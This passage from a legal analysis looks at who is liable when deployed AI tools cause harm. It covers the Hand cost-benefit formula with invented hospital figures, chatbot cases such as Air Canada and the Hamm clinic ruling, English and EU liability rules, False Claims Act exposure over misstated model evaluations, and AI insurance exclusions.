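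### Weighing the cost of a precaution

Hand later gave a rule for deciding which precautions a careful person takes. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The attendant who should have been aboard had left 21 hours earlier. Had he been there, he could have called two nearby tugs with pumps, which would have kept the barge afloat. Hand wrote in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) that an owner is careless to skip a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss.

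Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so it makes sense to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it avoids. In an example with invented numbers, the hospital's tool has a 4 per cent chance each year of causing one serious injury through a wrong summary, with a loss of $5 million, and a 1 per cent chance of letting an attacker steal records, with a loss of $8 million.

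| Precaution | Cost per year | Chance of a wrong-summary injury | Chance of a theft | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the tool on the hospital's own records | $60,000 | Falls from 4% to 1% | Stays at 1% | $150,000 |
| Switch to a model the government has evaluated | $120,000 | Falls from 4% to 3.9% | Falls from 1% to 0.4% | $53,000 |

The hospital's own test costs $60,000 and avoids $150,000 of expected loss (3 per cent of $5 million), so skipping it would be careless. The evaluated model avoids $5,000 of loss from wrong summaries and $48,000 from theft. Together these are less than half of what the model costs, so a reasonable hospital could decline to switch.

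A careful hospital would switch to an evaluated model if switching cost less than $53,000 a year, mainly to protect its records. If every leading model came with an evaluation at no extra cost, a buyer would need a good reason to choose one without it. An evaluation that covered hijacking would be worth more for a tool that can move money or control equipment than for a summariser, because hijacking such a tool could do more harm.

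Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody knows the true probabilities for a new AI tool. The formula is still useful for checking an argument, because a lawyer who applies it has to name the precaution and explain how much harm it would have avoided. For example, the argument that a hospital should have used an evaluated model is less convincing if the lawyer can't say what the evaluation would have found.

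### Recent decisions on organisations that deployed AI

Courts have readily held organisations responsible for what their chatbots tell people, but on grounds that have little to do with who tested the model.

In 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal heard a claim against Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal applied the ordinary rule that a company must take reasonable care to ensure its statements are accurate. It found that Air Canada had not done so and awarded $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

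A German decision of May 2026 describes more fully what a careful deployer does. A chatbot on a beauty clinic's website told a user that the clinic's two directors, known publicly as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had completed specialist training. The clinic argued that an outside firm had built the chatbot, that its source material was accurate and that nobody could have foreseen the error.

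The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of this, in a judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association. It treated the false answers as the clinic's own conduct under the law on unfair competition, so the association didn't have to prove that the clinic had been careless. The judges added that the clinic would have lost even if it had owed only a duty of care. Patients were obviously going to ask about the doctors' qualifications, and the court held health care businesses to especially strict standards. After the complaint, the clinic had easily fixed the chatbot with a new instruction and a filter for the word "specialist", so it could reasonably have done this before launch. The court gave permission to appeal.

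The Hamm judgment is a good guide to how a judge might approach the missed allergy. The judges asked whether the clinic could have foreseen an obvious question and checked the answer, and they didn't mention a government evaluation. The clinic lost despite proof that its source material was accurate, so a certificate for the underlying model probably wouldn't have protected it either.

In June 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. Schneier and Sanders (2026) recount in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management. The case is less informative about buyers' liability because Google built the system it was using.

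As of mid-June 2026 no American court appeared to have decided a similar case, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). In California, a 2025 law, AB 316, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was partly at fault. The best-known American suit over a chatbot, brought against the developer, Character.AI, after a teenager's death, was settled in January 2026 without a ruling on what counts as reasonable care.

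#### The English guidance of July 2026

English lawyers have detailed guidance on liability for AI harms but almost no cases. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement on the subject. The statement isn't law, but English judges have adopted some of the group's earlier statements, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out.

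According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks that a professional who does not properly investigate an AI system and check that it suits the task is likely to be in breach of duty, especially if the system is new or comes from an "untested provider". A claimant's lawyer might quote that phrase against a buyer of an unevaluated model, but the duty is to investigate, so a buyer that has tested the product on its own work has a good answer. The taskforce also thinks that courts may draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records makes it hard to prove what the AI did. The hospital should therefore keep its test results and a note of the version it used.

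The taskforce also thinks a health service trust could be liable for a fault in an outside company's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken every reasonable step, because a hospital can't delegate its duty to keep patients safe. The trust could seek a contribution from the developer, but a government evaluation would be no defence, which gives the trust less reason to insist on one.

The taskforce also suggests that a professional may sometimes be negligent for failing to use AI. In its example, a radiologist doesn't use a system that could have detected a cancer. If the best such system came from a small company like Dogwood, a hospital that refused to buy it because no government had evaluated it could have to defend that refusal in court.

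### Safe harbours tied to NIST frameworks

A safe harbour protects a defendant that followed a named practice. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some American states offer one to companies that follow frameworks such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A buyer could easily confuse following the framework with being tested by CAISI, which is also part of NIST, but a company follows the framework by organising its own work in a certain way, without a test by CAISI.

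Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as intentionally encouraging people to harm themselves. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A defendant has a defence if it discovers its own violation through methods such as adversarial testing. An internal review also counts if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. The defence applies only to actions under the Act, so a Texas hospital couldn't use it against a patient suing for negligence.

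Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 does apply to private lawsuits. A business sued for failing to prevent a data breach through reasonable security has a defence if it kept a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-171 (the standard behind CMMC) or FedRAMP's security assessment framework. The business has to prove that it conformed, and the defence covers claims in tort (civil wrongs such as negligence) but not breach of contract. The defence would be relevant if an attacker stole records through the summarising tool, but not if the tool missed an allergy.

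Neither statute mentions government evaluations of AI models. A legislature could easily add such an evaluation to Ohio's list, but the provision would be hard to apply while CAISI has no published standard for models to meet.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European law is about to make some injuries easier to claim for without proof of carelessness. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems supplied over the internet. (English law, by contrast, generally applies strict product liability to AI only when it is part of a physical product.)

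An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The damage can be death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to their property unless they use it only for work, or loss of data they don't use for work at all. Companies can't claim. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires.

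The manufacturer is normally liable. If it is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative. A hospital that only uses the summarising tool is therefore not the main defendant, although its patients can still sue it for negligence under national law.

#### When a buyer becomes the manufacturer

A buyer can become a manufacturer by selling a product under its own name, by developing one for its own use, or by substantially modifying one outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it or putting it into service. Product safety rules may define which changes are substantial. Where they don't, a change is substantial if it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment and creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

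If a hospital in Lyon buys a general writing assistant and trains it on old files to recommend drug doses, the hospital has probably become the manufacturer, because the developer never considered that use and a wrong dose is a new hazard. Changing the colours or adding the hospital's letterhead template would not make it the manufacturer. The EU AI Act's duties on users follow a similar idea. The Commission's high threshold for retraining a general-purpose model might not protect a buyer here, because even a small amount of retraining can remove a model's safeguards and increase the risk.

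Someone who modifies a product isn't liable for a defect in a part that the change didn't affect. The Lyon hospital could try to show that the defect was in the original model, but it would need good records of how the model behaved before and after the training. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses.

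The directive doesn't require a government evaluation or make one a defence. Complying with a legal requirement excuses a manufacturer only if the requirement itself caused the defect, which a voluntary test can't do. A court might still consider published findings when deciding how much safety people could expect. If a hospital trained a dosing tool on a model with published weaknesses, those findings would probably count against the hospital.

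### The False Claims Act

A false statement about an evaluation can cost a federal contractor much more than having no evaluation. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its loss from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a company can't protect itself by choosing not to check whether its statements are true. An employee who reports the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered.

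The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it tends to influence whether the government pays. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this a demanding test. If an agency keeps paying even though it knows about the violation, that is strong evidence that the violation wasn't material.

In the second round of the invented competition for the clinics' contract, Birch said it had switched to an evaluated model. It raised its price by $120,000 to cover the work and won by two points. If Birch never made the switch, it would be hard to call the statement immaterial, because Birch would have lost without the five points it earned from it.

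If a court measured the agency's loss as the extra $120,000, Birch would owe three times that, or $360,000. If Birch had sent 36 monthly invoices, the penalties would add at least $504,000, for a total of about $864,000. When a contractor won the work by fraud, some courts have counted everything the government paid as its loss. Under that approach, the damages alone could reach $9 million.

Birch could also make a subtler false statement. "Our model passed CAISI's evaluation" is false of any model, because CAISI has no pass mark. "CAISI evaluated our model" may be true when Birch signs the contract but become misleading after the developer replaces the evaluated version. If Birch honestly relied on a false statement from its cloud host, it probably didn't act knowingly, but it would have difficulty arguing this if its own engineers had warned that the statement was wrong. A company that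 collects attestations through flow-down terms therefore needs to read those attestations.

#### The cybersecurity settlements

The nearest precedents are cases about cybersecurity, which the Justice Department has pursued as a priority since 2021.

| Company | Year | Settlement | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with security requirements in defence and NASA contracts |
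| Penn State University | 2024 | $1.25 million | Failed to meet security requirements in defence and NASA contracts |
| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | Left a false security score on record, among other failures |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | Used a system that did not meet defence security requirements |
| Illumina | 2025 | $9.8 million | Sold agencies genetic sequencing machines with software vulnerabilities |

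MORSECORP, a defence contractor, reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In 2022 a consultant told the company that its true score was −142, but it didn't correct the record for almost a year. An AI supplier could make the same mistake by leaving an old test result in its sales documents after a new test gave a much worse one.

The Illumina case is a closer parallel to AI because it concerned a product the government bought rather than the contractor's own network. The department alleged that the company's claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. On that theory, a supplier that lied about an evaluation could be liable even if its model never harmed anyone.

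Settlements are weaker precedents than judgments, since companies often settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. None of these five settlements involved an evaluation of an AI model, but they show that the government treats untrue statements about technical assurance as fraud, and that settling usually costs millions of dollars.

The Act doesn't require anyone to get an evaluation. A hospital that bills Medicare also makes claims for federal money, but using an unevaluated model doesn't make its bills false, because Medicare doesn't require an evaluated one. If an agency did make evaluation a condition of payment, the Act would immediately provide a way to enforce it.

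### Warranties, indemnities and insurance

Most disputes between a buyer and its supplier will depend on their contract. A warranty is a promise that something is true of the product. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses if a particular thing goes wrong. The English taskforce expects companies to divide responsibility for AI mainly through contracts.

A buyer that cares about an evaluation can have the supplier warrant that it took place, naming the evaluator, the model version and the date. Even without a formal clause, the words "government-tested" in a brochure can become a binding promise if they form part of the deal, although suppliers often try to exclude such statements in their standard terms. But a warranty that a test took place gives a hospital no remedy if its AI tool misses a patient's allergy. The hospital would be better protected by a warranty that the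 tool will miss no more than an agreed share of allergies on the hospital's own test records.

Indemnities from the large AI companies mostly cover copyright and similar claims, not wrong answers. Suppliers also cap what they will pay. In an example that is also invented, if the hospital pays $200,000 a year and the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees, the hospital or its insurer would have to pay the other $4.8 million for a $5 million injury. The supplier may be unable to offer more because the developer has offered it even less. A&O Shearman calls suppliers in this position the "squeezed middle".

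Insurers have started to limit their own exposure. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and some other claims arising from generative AI under a business's general liability policy. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional errors. These exclusions depend on whether AI was involved, so a business would lose cover even if its model had been evaluated. The hospital should check its policies before paying for a better-tested model in the hope of staying insured.

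Other insurers sell cover for AI failures and do ask for tests. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla first assesses how well a system works, and the policy can pay out if performance later falls well below that level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance with a private standard for AI agents and regular independent testing.

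No insurer is publicly known to require a government evaluation, and an underwriter would have little use for one at present. To price a policy, an underwriter must estimate how often the customer's own system will fail and how much each failure will cost, and an unpublished test of hacking skill provides neither estimate. Cyber insurers are the most likely to start requiring evaluations, since a model's resistance to hijacking affects the claims they pay. AI insurers may prefer to fund their own laboratory, as fire insurers once funded William Merrill's electrical laboratory because they paid the claims for fires.
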